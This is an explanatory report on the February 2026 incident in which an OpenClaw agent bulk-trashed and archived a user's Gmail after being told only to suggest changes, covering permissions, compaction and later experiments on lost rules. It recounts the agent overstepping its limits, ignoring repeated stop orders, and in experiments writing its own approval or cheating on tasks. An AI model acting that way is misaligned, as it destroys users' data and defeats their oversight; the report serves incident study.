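# The OpenClaw inbox deletions of early 2026: what was reported and what has been verified

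## OpenClaw and its access to email in early 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, such as running commands, to complete a task. It runs on the user's own machine, and the user writes to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had bulk-deleted mail from her inbox even though she had told it to wait for her approval, and that she could not stop it from her phone. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which is one reason the story spread. How much mail such an agent could destroy depended on how the program worked, what permissions its user had granted, and which Gmail action it took, since people use "delete" for actions with very different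 consequences.

### A young program with several names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, after "Clawd", a pun on Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Steinberger writes in *Introducing OpenClaw* that Anthropic's lawyers asked him to change the name, and on 27 January the program became Moltbot. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". Guides and news stories from those weeks use Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw for the same program.

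OpenClaw spread very fast. When the project was last renamed, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and 2 million visitors in one week. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, reported over 114,000 stars when the project was two months old, and by 2 March it had 247,000. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and it does not show that the person installed the software.

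The number of installations is less certain. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts it in the millions within days of the program's breakthrough in late January. OpenClaw's website, as of November 2026, points to a magazine profile of Steinberger that gives a figure of half a million systems. The project's developers would have little reason to advertise the smaller number if the larger one were right, so "millions" is probably too high. *Agents Unleashed* also reports that Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, sold out as hobbyists bought them to run an agent day and night. Yue ran her agent on a Mac mini too.

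Sorting mail was among the first things the project advertised. Product Hunt's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot)*, an entry in a directory of new software, preserves the website's earlier slogan, "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar". "Clears" could mean either filing mail or deleting it. The website has since replaced "Clears your inbox" with "Organizes your inbox", but it still features one user's set-up for "clearing 10,000 emails".

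On 14 February 2026 Steinberger announced plans to join OpenAI and hand the project to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, an independent US non-profit with OpenAI among its donors, now runs it. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documents a further release in October. The website offers "full access or sandboxed" operation. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access, and The Register noted in its review of version 2.0 that it is off by default.

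### From a chat message to a command

OpenClaw runs on a computer called the host, not on the phone where the user types. Messages go from the phone to the chat service and then to the host, where part of OpenClaw runs continuously in the background, waiting for messages. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an explainer from the United Nations University, adds that the program also wakes at intervals to check for things to do, so it can start work without a new message.

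*Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how OpenClaw handles a message such as "archive last week's newsletters". OpenClaw first finds the session to which the message belongs, which is the stored record of that conversation. It then assembles the text for the model from its own basic instructions, notes on the available tools, certain files that it loads afresh (where a user can keep standing instructions), the conversation so far, and the new message. OpenClaw sends all of this to a language model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI rather than on the host.

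The model returns text that may include a reply to the user, a request to use a tool, or both. For email, the important tool is the shell, the part of an operating system that accepts typed commands. In the newsletter example, the model might first issue a command that lists the past week's mail. OpenClaw runs the command on the host, adds the output to the session, and sends the updated session back to the model. The model can then use the list to issue a second command that removes the newsletters from the inbox. OpenClaw sends back that output too, and the loop continues until the model returns an answer with no command. OpenClaw delivers this answer to the chat and saves the record.

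A run lasts from the prompt until the agent finishes or something aborts it. It can include one command or hundreds, and the loop itself does not require the model to consult the user between them. OpenClaw does have approval gates, which can hold a shell command until the user allows it. Where no gate applies, OpenClaw executes the command without waiting for approval.

OpenClaw works on one run at a time within a session. If the user sends another message during a run, OpenClaw may hold it until the run ends or add it to the current run, depending on the settings. If the message is a stop phrase, however, OpenClaw's own code recognises it and aborts the run without involving the model.

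This account is based on documentation from May 2026, about three months after the events. It very likely holds for February too, because the 19 January version of the same page, OpenClaw's *Agent Loop (Clawdbot)* (2026), opens with a nearly identical description of the loop. The finer settings are less certain. For example, the May documentation lists a default time limit of 48 hours per run, which may have been different in February.

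### What the model has in front of it

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. For an instruction from the start of a conversation to affect the fortieth command, OpenClaw has to include it, in some form, in the text it sends for that command. That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of words. Three English words typically make about four tokens.

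Email quickly fills a model's context window. A hundred messages of 300 words each come to 30,000 words, or roughly 40,000 tokens, not counting headers, link addresses and formatting. The user's instruction may be only twenty words among them. An inbox with years of mail is far more likely to fill the window than a small test mailbox, even when the request is the same. When a session is about to outgrow the window, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction.

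### gog, the tool that reaches Gmail

OpenClaw connected to Gmail through a separate program, gog (in full, gogcli), which Steinberger also wrote. It lets a person or a program use Google's services through typed commands, which suits an agent well because a language model produces text. Its *Changelog* dates the first public release to 12 December 2025 and the addition of batch operations on mail, which change many messages with one command, to 26 December.

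An agent can work through a mailbox of any size in batches by alternating between two commands from gogcli's manual. `gog gmail search 'newer_than:7d' --max 10` lists up to ten conversations from the past seven days. `gog gmail batch modify`, followed by message IDs and `--remove INBOX`, removes all those messages from the inbox at once.

The model learns about gog from a skill, a text file that explains what a tool does and gives examples of its use. Playbooks' *gog skill*, a copy from April 2026, lists commands for searching, drafting and sending mail, and includes the instruction "Confirm before sending mail or creating events." It has no examples of archiving or deleting mail and no instruction to confirm before doing either. If the February text was the same, a model emptying an inbox had no warning from the skill and would have had to find the commands elsewhere, such as in gog's built-in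 help, which an agent with a shell can easily read. The instruction to confirm before sending mail is only text in the model's input, and nothing in the file enforces it.

The permissions that the user grants to gog set harder limits on the agent. To connect an account, the user runs a command on the host and agrees to a list of permissions on a Google page that opens in the browser. gog stores the resulting key on the host and reuses it, so nobody has to log in again. Google's servers then accept the agent's commands as coming from a program that the account's owner has authorised.

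The access that owners granted by default changed in the weeks before Yue's post. Version 0.6.1 of gogcli (2026), dated 15 January, requested full access to Gmail. Google's developer guide says this permission includes immediate and permanent deletion of mail, "bypassing the trash". A slightly later copy of gogcli's manual, dated by its list of features to between 22 January and 14 February, lists a narrower default permission that lets a program read, send and relabel mail but not delete it immediately and permanently.

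The worst that an agent could do with gog in February therefore depended on when its user had connected the account. A user who connected it in mid-January had probably given the agent the power to delete mail permanently, and may well have kept that permission after updating gog, because the stored key keeps the permissions granted when the account was connected. A user who connected the account a few weeks later had not given the agent that power unless they asked for additional permissions.

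Users could choose tighter settings. Since 10 January, gog had offered a read-only connection that prevented any changes to the mailbox, but an agent using it couldn't tidy an inbox. Users could also restrict which commands the agent could use, but only by whole service, such as allowing calendar commands but not Gmail ones. There was no equally simple way to allow searching and archiving while forbidding deletion. By September 2026, gogcli offered this control through lists of the exact commands an agent may use.

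According to the *Changelog*, from 26 December onwards destructive commands needed the extra word `--force` whenever no person was at the terminal to answer a prompt. This is a sensible precaution against accidents in scripts written in advance, but it protects less against an agent's mistakes, because the model writes its own commands and can add `--force` itself.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realised. Much of the concern that month was about attackers, particularly prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. Steinberger's announcement, as excerpted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), warned that the whole industry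 had yet to solve that problem. But Shea-Blymyer's concern also applies without an attacker, because broad permissions can do the same damage when the agent misunderstands what its owner wants.

### Archiving, trashing and permanent deletion

Gmail treats the inbox as a label on a message, and archiving removes the label. Google's *Archive Gmail messages* explains that the message disappears from the inbox but stays in the account under "All mail". The user can find it by search and move it back at any time, and if someone replies to it, it returns to the inbox. Archiving a thousand messages by mistake loses no mail, but it is a nuisance, mainly because the user then has to work out which of the messages in "All mail" had been in the inbox.

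Gmail's Delete button moves a message to the trash. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, the message currently stays there for 30 days, during which the user can move it out again. Google then deletes it permanently. An owner who notices a mass trashing within 30 days can therefore recover everything, provided that nobody has emptied the trash.

Users cannot recover a permanently deleted message themselves. If the account belongs to an organisation that uses Google Workspace, the paid version for companies and schools, an administrator can restore the message within 25 days of its permanent deletion, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Ordinary private accounts have no administrator who can do this.

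gog's commands do not follow the everyday meaning of these words. To archive, the agent removes the inbox label, and the word "archive" need not appear in the command at all. To trash, it can add Gmail's trash label in the same way; later versions, as Tessl's *gog gmail* shows, have a separate `trash` command. `gog gmail batch delete`, on the other hand, does not do what Gmail's Delete button does. A later manual for gog describes it as permanent deletion and says that it requires the full-access permission. If the command already worked that way in February, an agent that used it would either have erased the messages or, with the narrower permission, have received an error and changed nothing.

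All three outcomes look the same in the inbox because the messages disappear from the list. A user can tell them apart only by checking the command or looking in "All mail" and the trash.

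## What Summer Yue asked for and what her screenshots show

Nearly all the evidence on Yue's case comes from one thread on X. She posted a short account with screenshots of her chat with the agent, then replied to some commenters. The screenshots show messages and commands, but not the mailbox. The account of what happened before and after that chat relies on Yue's word. Reporters have added a few details, often without giving a source.

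### The toy inbox and the real one

Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the part of Meta that develops its most advanced AI models. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that she came to Meta through its deal with Scale, the AI data company that Alexandr Wang ran before joining Meta. Some outlets overstated her position. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* does so in its headline but gives a title close to her real one in the text. Her job is why so many people cared about the story, but nobody has reported that she was using the agent for work. She ran OpenClaw on her own Mac mini, and according to Landymore, Meta was among the companies that had banned the agent from employees' work machines.

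Yue had first tried the agent on what she called her toy inbox. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), a repost of TechCrunch's article on the case, describes it as smaller, with less important contents. Yue wrote that the workflow had run there "for weeks", and Landymore quotes her as writing that the agent had "gained" her "trust". OpenClaw was only three months old, so few people can have tested it for much longer.

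Nobody has reported how many messages the toy inbox held or what the agent did with them. But Yue wrote "This has been working well for my toy inbox" straight after quoting her instruction to wait, so "this" most likely includes the instruction. If so, the agent had spent weeks suggesting changes and waiting for her approval, and she had some reason to expect the same again. She could not learn from the trial how the agent would behave in a much larger mailbox, and she blamed the failure on her real inbox being "too huge".

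Before the incident, Yue had also tried to make the agent more cautious by editing the files that hold its standing instructions. When someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her reply: "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Her better-known explanation is that the agent simply lost her instruction, but in this reply she was less certain and still unsure whether something else had caused the agent to act.

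Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue told OpenClaw to check her real inbox while it was archiving old email from some of her accounts. The article gives no source for this, but Yue's wording lends it some support, because she asked the agent to check "this inbox too", which implies it had already handled another one. That other inbox could have been the toy inbox, though, and the word "too" doesn't show whether the agent was still working on it. If Tom's Hardware is right, the same conversation already contained permission to change mail in some accounts when Yue withheld that permission for her real inbox.

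Tom's Hardware and LatestLY both describe the real inbox as her personal email, but IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says the agent nearly erased her "professional correspondence". None of the posts these outlets quote mentions work email, and a personal account is more likely. The commands in the screenshot show that it was a Gmail account.

### The instruction and its shorter version

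In her viral post, Yue described telling OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". (To speedrun a video game is to try to finish it as fast as possible.) "Confirm before acting" was a paraphrase. The message itself, which she gave in a reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, opened with "Check this inbox too" and told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

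Yue's actual message asked the agent for suggestions, and any archiving or deleting would come later, if she ordered it. The paraphrase suggests instead that the agent had a job to do and had to check with her before each step. By her account, she had not yet requested a clean-up, so the agent did more than skip a confirmation during one. IBTimes UK wrongly reports that Yue assigned the agent to clean her email and that it misinterpreted her.

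It is hard to see how the agent could have misread the message. Questions about what counts as approval, or whether approval for one batch of mail covers the next, arise only once the owner has approved something, and Yue wrote that the agent had acted without her approval. To work, the instruction had to be in the model's context each time it chose a command, and Yue believes that compaction had removed it by then.

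Yue's quotation of herself is our only source for the exact words of her instruction. One of her later screenshots indirectly supports it. In that screenshot, she reminds the agent that she had asked it "to not action on anything until I approve". The unusual verb "action" appears in both places, which fits her having typed something very close to what she quoted, though both are her own descriptions. Press reports have added other versions. Landymore misquotes the viral post as "confirm before action". *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) gives "Check with me" as the kind of prompt she had used in her trial, but that phrase isn't in the posts that other outlets quote.

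Yue typed the instruction into the chat, a direct message on WhatsApp according to Landymore, and did not put it in one of the files that OpenClaw reloads. No outlet reports when she sent it, how long the agent read her mail before it began removing it, or whether the agent offered her a suggestion. In its later apology, the agent wrote that it had not shown her a plan.

### Four messages in three minutes

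Willison reprinted the first screenshot on his weblog with a written description for readers who cannot see it. The description gives a time for each of Yue's four messages, from 6:00 to 6:03 PM, but none for the agent's commands. Landymore quotes several of the commands between her messages, which gives at least a rough order.

OpenClaw was posting its shell commands to the chat, each marked "Exec", for "execute", so Yue could follow from her phone what was happening on the Mac mini. One command, `gog gmail search 'in:inbox' --max 20 -a`, lists up to twenty conversations from the inbox and changes nothing. This fits her instruction, since the agent would need to list the mail before suggesting what to delete. But listing mail is also the first half of the cycle for emptying a mailbox in batches, so we can't tell from the command alone which the agent was doing.

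Other commands stored an email address under the name ACCT, presumably short for "account". Yue had covered the addresses in grey. The "-a" at the end of the search probably also told gog which mailbox to use. This suggests that the agent could reach more than one account, as Tom's Hardware reports. HackerNoon's *Your Agent Doesn't Need to Be Malicious to Ruin Your Day* goes further, saying that the agent looped through several accounts while Yue tried to stop it. Willison's description does not establish that, because the hidden addresses could all be the same.

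At 6:00 Yue asked the agent, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". She had not yet told it to stop. Willison's description includes no answer, only further commands.

The best-known line in the screenshot begins "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and makes an exception for mail already in "my keep list". The original has a # sign before it, which in a shell marks a comment that the computer skips when it runs the command. Language models often write such comments to label the code that follows. Yue was reading these labels as the commands went by. They were not replies to her, though Landymore presents this line as something the AI said to her and the later ones as the AI "blowing her off".

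The comment shows that the model was choosing mail mainly by date, so a message could be trashed just for being more than a few days old. The keep list means that the model had exempted some messages, though nobody has reported how many or why. "Nuclear option" suggests that it had tried something more selective first. The comment says "trash", which in Gmail is not permanent deletion. It also describes an action, although Yue had asked for a suggestion.

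Yue answered "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02. Landymore runs these two messages together as a single reply, then quotes two further comments, "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" and a note to "keep looping" until all the old mail is gone. The word "remaining" implies that the agent had already dealt with some of the old mail, or at least was operating as if it had.

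In programming, "looping" means repeating the same commands until some condition holds, in this case presumably until a search for old mail finds nothing. If the agent wrote such a loop, a single command could have removed many batches of mail without the model making any further decision. Willison's description includes the comment but not the code beneath it, so we cannot tell whether the repetition happened inside one command or across many.

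After the question at 6:00, Yue ordered OpenClaw to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, the last time writing "STOP OPENCLAW". Tom's Hardware counts only two of these orders. All three failed to end the run because of how OpenClaw treats messages that arrive while it is working.

The screenshot is good evidence that the agent kept issuing commands meant to remove mail after its owner had told it not to. It is weaker evidence of what happened to the mail, because Willison's description includes neither the commands that would have trashed it nor Gmail's output. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, cautiously states that the agent "attempted to delete emails".

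### The run to the Mac mini

Yue ended the run at the computer rather than by message. She wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", and later told the agent that she had "killed all the processes on the host". A process is a running program, and killing it means having the operating system end it by force. This works whatever the model would have done next, because the software that carries out its commands is no longer running. It doesn't bring back any mail the agent has already moved.

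No screenshot shows this part, and nobody has reported how long it took. Even a minute or two after 6:03 could have added a lot to the damage, because a batch command can change many messages at once. IBTimes UK describes Yue sprinting across her home and watching thousands of messages vanish, but her quoted posts mention neither detail. The only figure in her screenshots is "hundreds", and it comes from the agent.

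### The apology and the new rule

Yue must then have started OpenClaw again, because another screenshot shows her asking it what had happened. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* has the fullest version of the exchange. Yue asked whether the agent remembered her request not to act without her approval, and wrote that it seemed to have been deleting her emails anyway. The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It added that she was right to be upset and that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her the plan or getting her consent.

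The bot could have written "Yes, I remember" by agreeing with Yue, whether or not her original instruction was still in its context window while it was removing the mail. A language model generates its answer from the text it is given, and her question already contained both the rule and the accusation. Much of the press read too much into the reply by treating it as a confession. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the bot acknowledged remembering the order, and LatestLY says it admitted to "consciously violating" her rule.

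The rest of the answer is more informative. Yue had asked only about deleting, but the model distinguished trashing from archiving and gave a rough number. It could have taken these details from the session record, which OpenClaw stores on the host and which would normally survive when its processes are killed. It could also have made them up, as language models sometimes do when describing their own earlier work. The answer is therefore a lead on what happened to the mail, not a reliable count. It suggests that "deleting", the word in Yue's viral post, covered at least two different actions, neither of them permanent deletion.

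The agent also said in its answer that it had already written a "hard rule" into its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." According to LatestLY, the rule covered messages and calendars as well as email. Tom's Hardware identifies the memory file as MEMORY.md, one of the files OpenClaw can reload after compaction.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent's statement about its memory file, but not the file. If the agent did write the rule there, her request had gone from a chat message to a standing instruction, which is an improvement. But the rule would still be only text that the model reads, without the enforced approval that OpenClaw's gates provide. The model could not guarantee the last line of its apology, "It won't happen again".

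### Yue's explanation on X

Michael Kove, a software developer named by IBTimes UK, asked Yue on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied. "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." She added that she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked on the toy inbox, and that "Real inboxes hit different." If her account is accurate, the incident was not staged.

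The "rookie mistake" Yue admitted to was assuming that the agent would be safe in a large mailbox because it had succeeded in a small one. She did not withdraw her claim that she had told it to wait, or say that she had approved any of the deletions, so her admission is not evidence that the agent followed her orders.

She answered many questions on X but did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment, according to PoweredbyAI's repost. Later accounts contain no new statements from her. Ahmed's column of 5 March draws on the same February posts. The AI Incident Database's editors created an entry on 18 June, which is based on a single press report and apparently draws on those posts too.

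### Sunday or Monday

Reports give different dates for Yue's post. Landymore writes that she posted on Sunday, Gizmodo reports "over the weekend", and HackerNoon gives 22 February, which was that Sunday. The copies of her post in Windows Central and IBTimes UK are dated Monday 23 February, which is also the date the AI Incident Database gives for the incident itself.

Her post's ID number settles the matter, because X encodes the time of posting in it. The last 22 binary digits distinguish posts made in the same millisecond, and the digits before them count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves only that count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657, the number of milliseconds between the start of 1970 and that moment in 2010, gives the time of posting in milliseconds since the start of 1970, which is how computers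 conventionally count time.

For Yue's post the calculation is:

- 2025774069124399363 ÷ 4,194,304 = 482,982,175,141, without the remainder
- 482,982,175,141 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,771,817,149,798 milliseconds

That is 03:25:49 UTC on Monday 23 February, or 7:25 PM on Sunday 22 February in California. Both sets of reports are right about the post and differ only because they use different time zones.

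The method can be checked against an unrelated post whose creation time is recorded elsewhere. SuperX, a service that collects data about posts on X, lists post 1930621146682282298 as created at 1,749,130,925,000 milliseconds, which falls on 5 June 2025. The same calculation gives 1,749,130,925,232, a difference of 232 milliseconds. SuperX appears to round its times to whole seconds, which would explain the difference.

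This establishes when Yue posted, but not when the events she described took place. Willison's description of the first screenshot gives clock times without a date or time zone. If Yue's phone was on California time and the exchange took place that Sunday, her last order to stop came about 80 minutes before she posted. That would have given her enough time to reach the Mac mini, restart the agent, question it and write the post.

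The "nuclear option" comment narrows the range of dates a little. An agent is unlikely to sort mail by whether it is older than 15 February before that date has arrived, so the exchange very likely took place in the week before the post. The cut-off is also exactly seven days before Sunday 22 February, which would make sense if the agent was keeping the last week's mail. The incident therefore most likely happened on 22 February as well, but neither Yue's quoted posts nor the screenshot confirms it.

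## How the instruction to wait may have been lost

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. In her explanation, which Willison reprints, she said that her "real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction" and that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". She could have seen that compaction happened, because OpenClaw reports it, but she would have had to read the summary to know that the instruction was lost, and nobody has published the summary. Later experiments have reproduced something very similar to what she described, but other explanations also fit the screenshots.

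### How OpenClaw compacted a session

In February 2026 OpenClaw left most of this work to Pi, an open-source agent engine built into it. *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026), an OpenClaw technical page dated 25 February, describes two triggers. If a request was too long for the model's context window, the model's provider returned an error, and Pi compacted the session and tried again. Pi also compacted after a completed turn if the session was too close to the limit to leave a reserve of tokens for the next prompt and the model's answer. OpenClaw set this reserve to at least 20,000 tokens by default.

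According to Pi's *Compaction & Branch Summarization*, which may describe a slightly later version, Pi then counts back from the newest message until it has about 20,000 tokens, and keeps those messages word for word. It sends the older messages to a language model to summarize. From then on, the agent's model receives the summary and the recent messages, but not the older ones.

Pi normally cuts between turns. A turn begins with a message from the user and includes everything the agent does until the user's next message. When an agent works through a large mailbox after a single request, the turn can be much longer than 20,000 tokens. Pi then cuts inside the turn and summarises its early part, including the request that started it. If Yue's instruction was in the message that started such a turn, it was in the part that Pi summarised.

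The summary follows Pi's template, which has headings such as "Goal", "Progress" and "Next Steps". A rule like Yue's would fit under "Constraints & Preferences", the heading for requirements the user has mentioned, but it survived only if the summarising model put it there.

OpenClaw puts standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation in each request to the model. Compaction does not change the system prompt, so these instructions did not depend on the summary. In an April copy of the source code (OpenClaw, 2026), the software also repeats two sections of AGENTS.md after compaction, "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", with a limit of 1,800 characters. Yue's version may not have had this feature.

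Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw also told the agent to save lasting information to files on the host, without showing the exchange to the user. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), a user guide from mid-February, calls this a "silent memory flush". The flush could have preserved Yue's instruction, but only if the model had written it down and the note had later re-entered the model's context.

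### A worked example

Nobody has reported which model Yue used or how she had configured OpenClaw, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens, the fixed instructions take up 15,000, OpenClaw keeps 20,000 in reserve, and an average email takes 800. The session reaches the threshold after about 206 emails:

(200,000 − 15,000 − 20,000) ÷ 800 = 165,000 ÷ 800 ≈ 206

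The memory flush is due 4,000 tokens before the compaction threshold, after about 201 emails. If the agent reads all the emails in one turn, Pi may not check the threshold before the turn ends. Compaction would then start only when the provider rejected a request as too long, after about 231 emails.

If Pi compacts at 206 emails, it keeps roughly the last 25 and summarises the other 181 along with the user's request. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model summarised sessions of about 100,000 tokens using Pi's template, and the summaries averaged about 450 to 660 tokens. In this example, a 600-token summary would replace about 145,000 tokens of mail.

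The session then has room for about 180 more emails before the next compaction, so processing a mailbox of 1,000 emails would take five compactions. According to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), OpenClaw's later compactions fold new messages into the previous summary. A rule missing from the first summary will therefore usually be missing from later ones, unless the user repeats it.

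Other assumptions give very different results. With a window of a million tokens, which some models offer, the agent would reach the threshold after about 1,206 emails. If it read only senders and subject lines, at perhaps 50 tokens per email, even the smaller window would have room for 3,300. Yue's screenshot shows the agent searching for mail, but not how much of each message it read. Her inbox may have had to be very large to trigger compaction, and she described it as very large.

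The example also shows how the toy inbox could have worked for weeks without revealing the problem. A mailbox with fewer than 200 such emails would not reach the threshold in one pass. The conversation wouldn't necessarily have grown over the weeks either, because by default OpenClaw started a new session with the first message after 4 a.m. each day.

### How "suggest" can become "delete"

A summary can describe the work quite well and still lose the user's rule. This invented example follows part of Pi's template:

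- Goal: Clean up the user's inbox by archiving or deleting old mail.
- Constraints & Preferences: Keep receipts, travel bookings and mail from family.
- Next Steps: Go through the remaining messages and remove everything that is not on the keep list.

A model that receives this summary has a clear task, the wrong constraint, and no reason to wait.

Yue's message asked only for suggestions and also told the agent not to act. If the summary had dropped only the instruction not to act, the agent's task would still have been to suggest. If compaction explains the deletions, the summary probably also changed "suggest what you would archive or delete" to something like "archive or delete".

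In an experimental session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a user asked an agent for suggestions and told it not to act. The summary of the session left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

### Experiments on lost rules

That session comes from an experiment that Wang and colleagues modelled on Yue's case. They built a mailbox of 460 emails, mostly from the published archive of the energy company Enron, and asked an agent to suggest deletions, telling it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. It could list, read and trash mail, and no software check could block a deletion. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using Pi's template.

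The researchers made 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." None of the phrases gave permission to delete. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary.

Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, and 25 of the 100 continuations started from those five. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations without the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the continuations without it. These percentages are rough because 20 summaries is a small sample.

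The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is possible, but not how likely it is in her case. Her model may have been much better than gpt-oss-120b at writing summaries. The researchers also removed all the old messages, whereas OpenClaw kept the latest 20,000 tokens, in which the agent might have repeated the rule. A scripted "Keep going." might encourage an agent to act, even though it doesn't authorise anything, and nobody has reported that Yue sent such a message.

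Wang and colleagues also tested many other rules in longer collections of chats and agent sessions, and found that a rule's position made a large difference. In one set of agent sessions, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's template kept 36% of the rules placed at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. An instruction given before the agent reads hundreds of emails is at the start, where the model kept the fewest rules. Calling the rule important helped, but most summaries still lost it.

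Stronger models do better, at least in programming. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and the coding agent Claude Code. One language model collected 269 of the users' instructions, and another checked whether the next summary had kept each one. The summaries kept 81% overall. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait is more like those in the last two groups.

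Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model mainly keeps what the agent needs to continue. To finish a program, an agent needs the description of what to build but not the instruction to ask first. They point out that the rules disappeared even though their prompt explicitly instructed the model to include them, as Pi's template also does.

In a separate test, the same researchers gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. OpenClaw supported Claude Opus 4.6 by late February. A single compaction may well have kept Yue's instruction if she was using that model, but probably didn't if she was using one more like GPT-5.3-Codex. The number of missing rules also grew with repeated compaction, from about one in the first summary to about two in the tenth.

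Tom's Hardware writes that a rule typed into the chat was "borderline guaranteed" to be forgotten sooner or later. That is reasonable for a weak summariser or a session with many compactions, but too strong for one compaction by a good model.

### Other explanations for the deletions

Yue may have had direct evidence that compaction took place. In verbose mode, OpenClaw posts a notice to the chat after it compacts a session. Her agent was posting its commands there, which suggests this mode was on. OpenClaw also stores each summary in the session file on the host, next to the original messages. That file could show whether the summary still contained her instruction, but she hasn't published it. CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that the public sources don't independently confirm that compaction was the cause.

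Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive, which Yue said she might have missed. OpenClaw would have reloaded such an instruction after compaction, while her request to wait would have survived only if the summary included it. The leftover instruction could therefore have made the loss worse. It is less convincing as the only cause, because the same instruction files were presumably in place when the agent worked well on the toy inbox.

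Tom's Hardware reports archiving in some of Yue's accounts, and the agent may also have treated permission for that as permission to clear her real inbox. Its "keep list" and 15 February cut-off date look like the rules of a clean-up already under way.

They could just as well come from preparing suggestions, since an agent has to sort mail into what to keep and what to remove before it can suggest anything. Tom's Hardware also describes the job as archiving, whereas the agent wrote "trash" in the comment shown in the screenshot. Permission to archive mail wouldn't by itself explain moving it to the trash.

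Carried-over permission and compaction could both have contributed. When compaction summarizes two similar jobs, it can easily merge them into one, such as "clean up old mail in all accounts", and drop a restriction that applied to only one of them. This would explain the date, the list and the missing instruction, but it depends on a detail that Tom's Hardware reports without a source.

It is also possible that the model still had Yue's instruction and disregarded it, as agents sometimes do. In a second version of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and deleted mail at the same time. Salle and colleagues likewise found agents cheating before the first compaction,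 when all the rules were still in their context.

The agent's failure to obey Yue's later orders to stop is weak evidence for this explanation, because OpenClaw may have held those messages back from the model. Its later reply, "Yes, I remember," doesn't help either, because her question had just restated the rule. A better test would have been to ask the agent, without mentioning the rule, to quote her first message about the inbox, though it could still have looked the message up in the session file.

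A software fault could have removed the instruction too. On 24 February OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.23, which fixed a problem in a mode called safeguard compaction. When OpenClaw couldn't generate a summary in this mode, it had sometimes replaced the older history with a note that the summary was unavailable. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.22* (2026) lists improvements to safeguard compaction, so the mode existed by January, before Yue's post. Nobody has reported whether she used it.

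This fault would have erased the task along with the rule, but the agent in the screenshot still had a keep list and a plan for the remaining mail. Those details could have survived in the recent messages that OpenClaw kept, but an incomplete summary is a simpler explanation.

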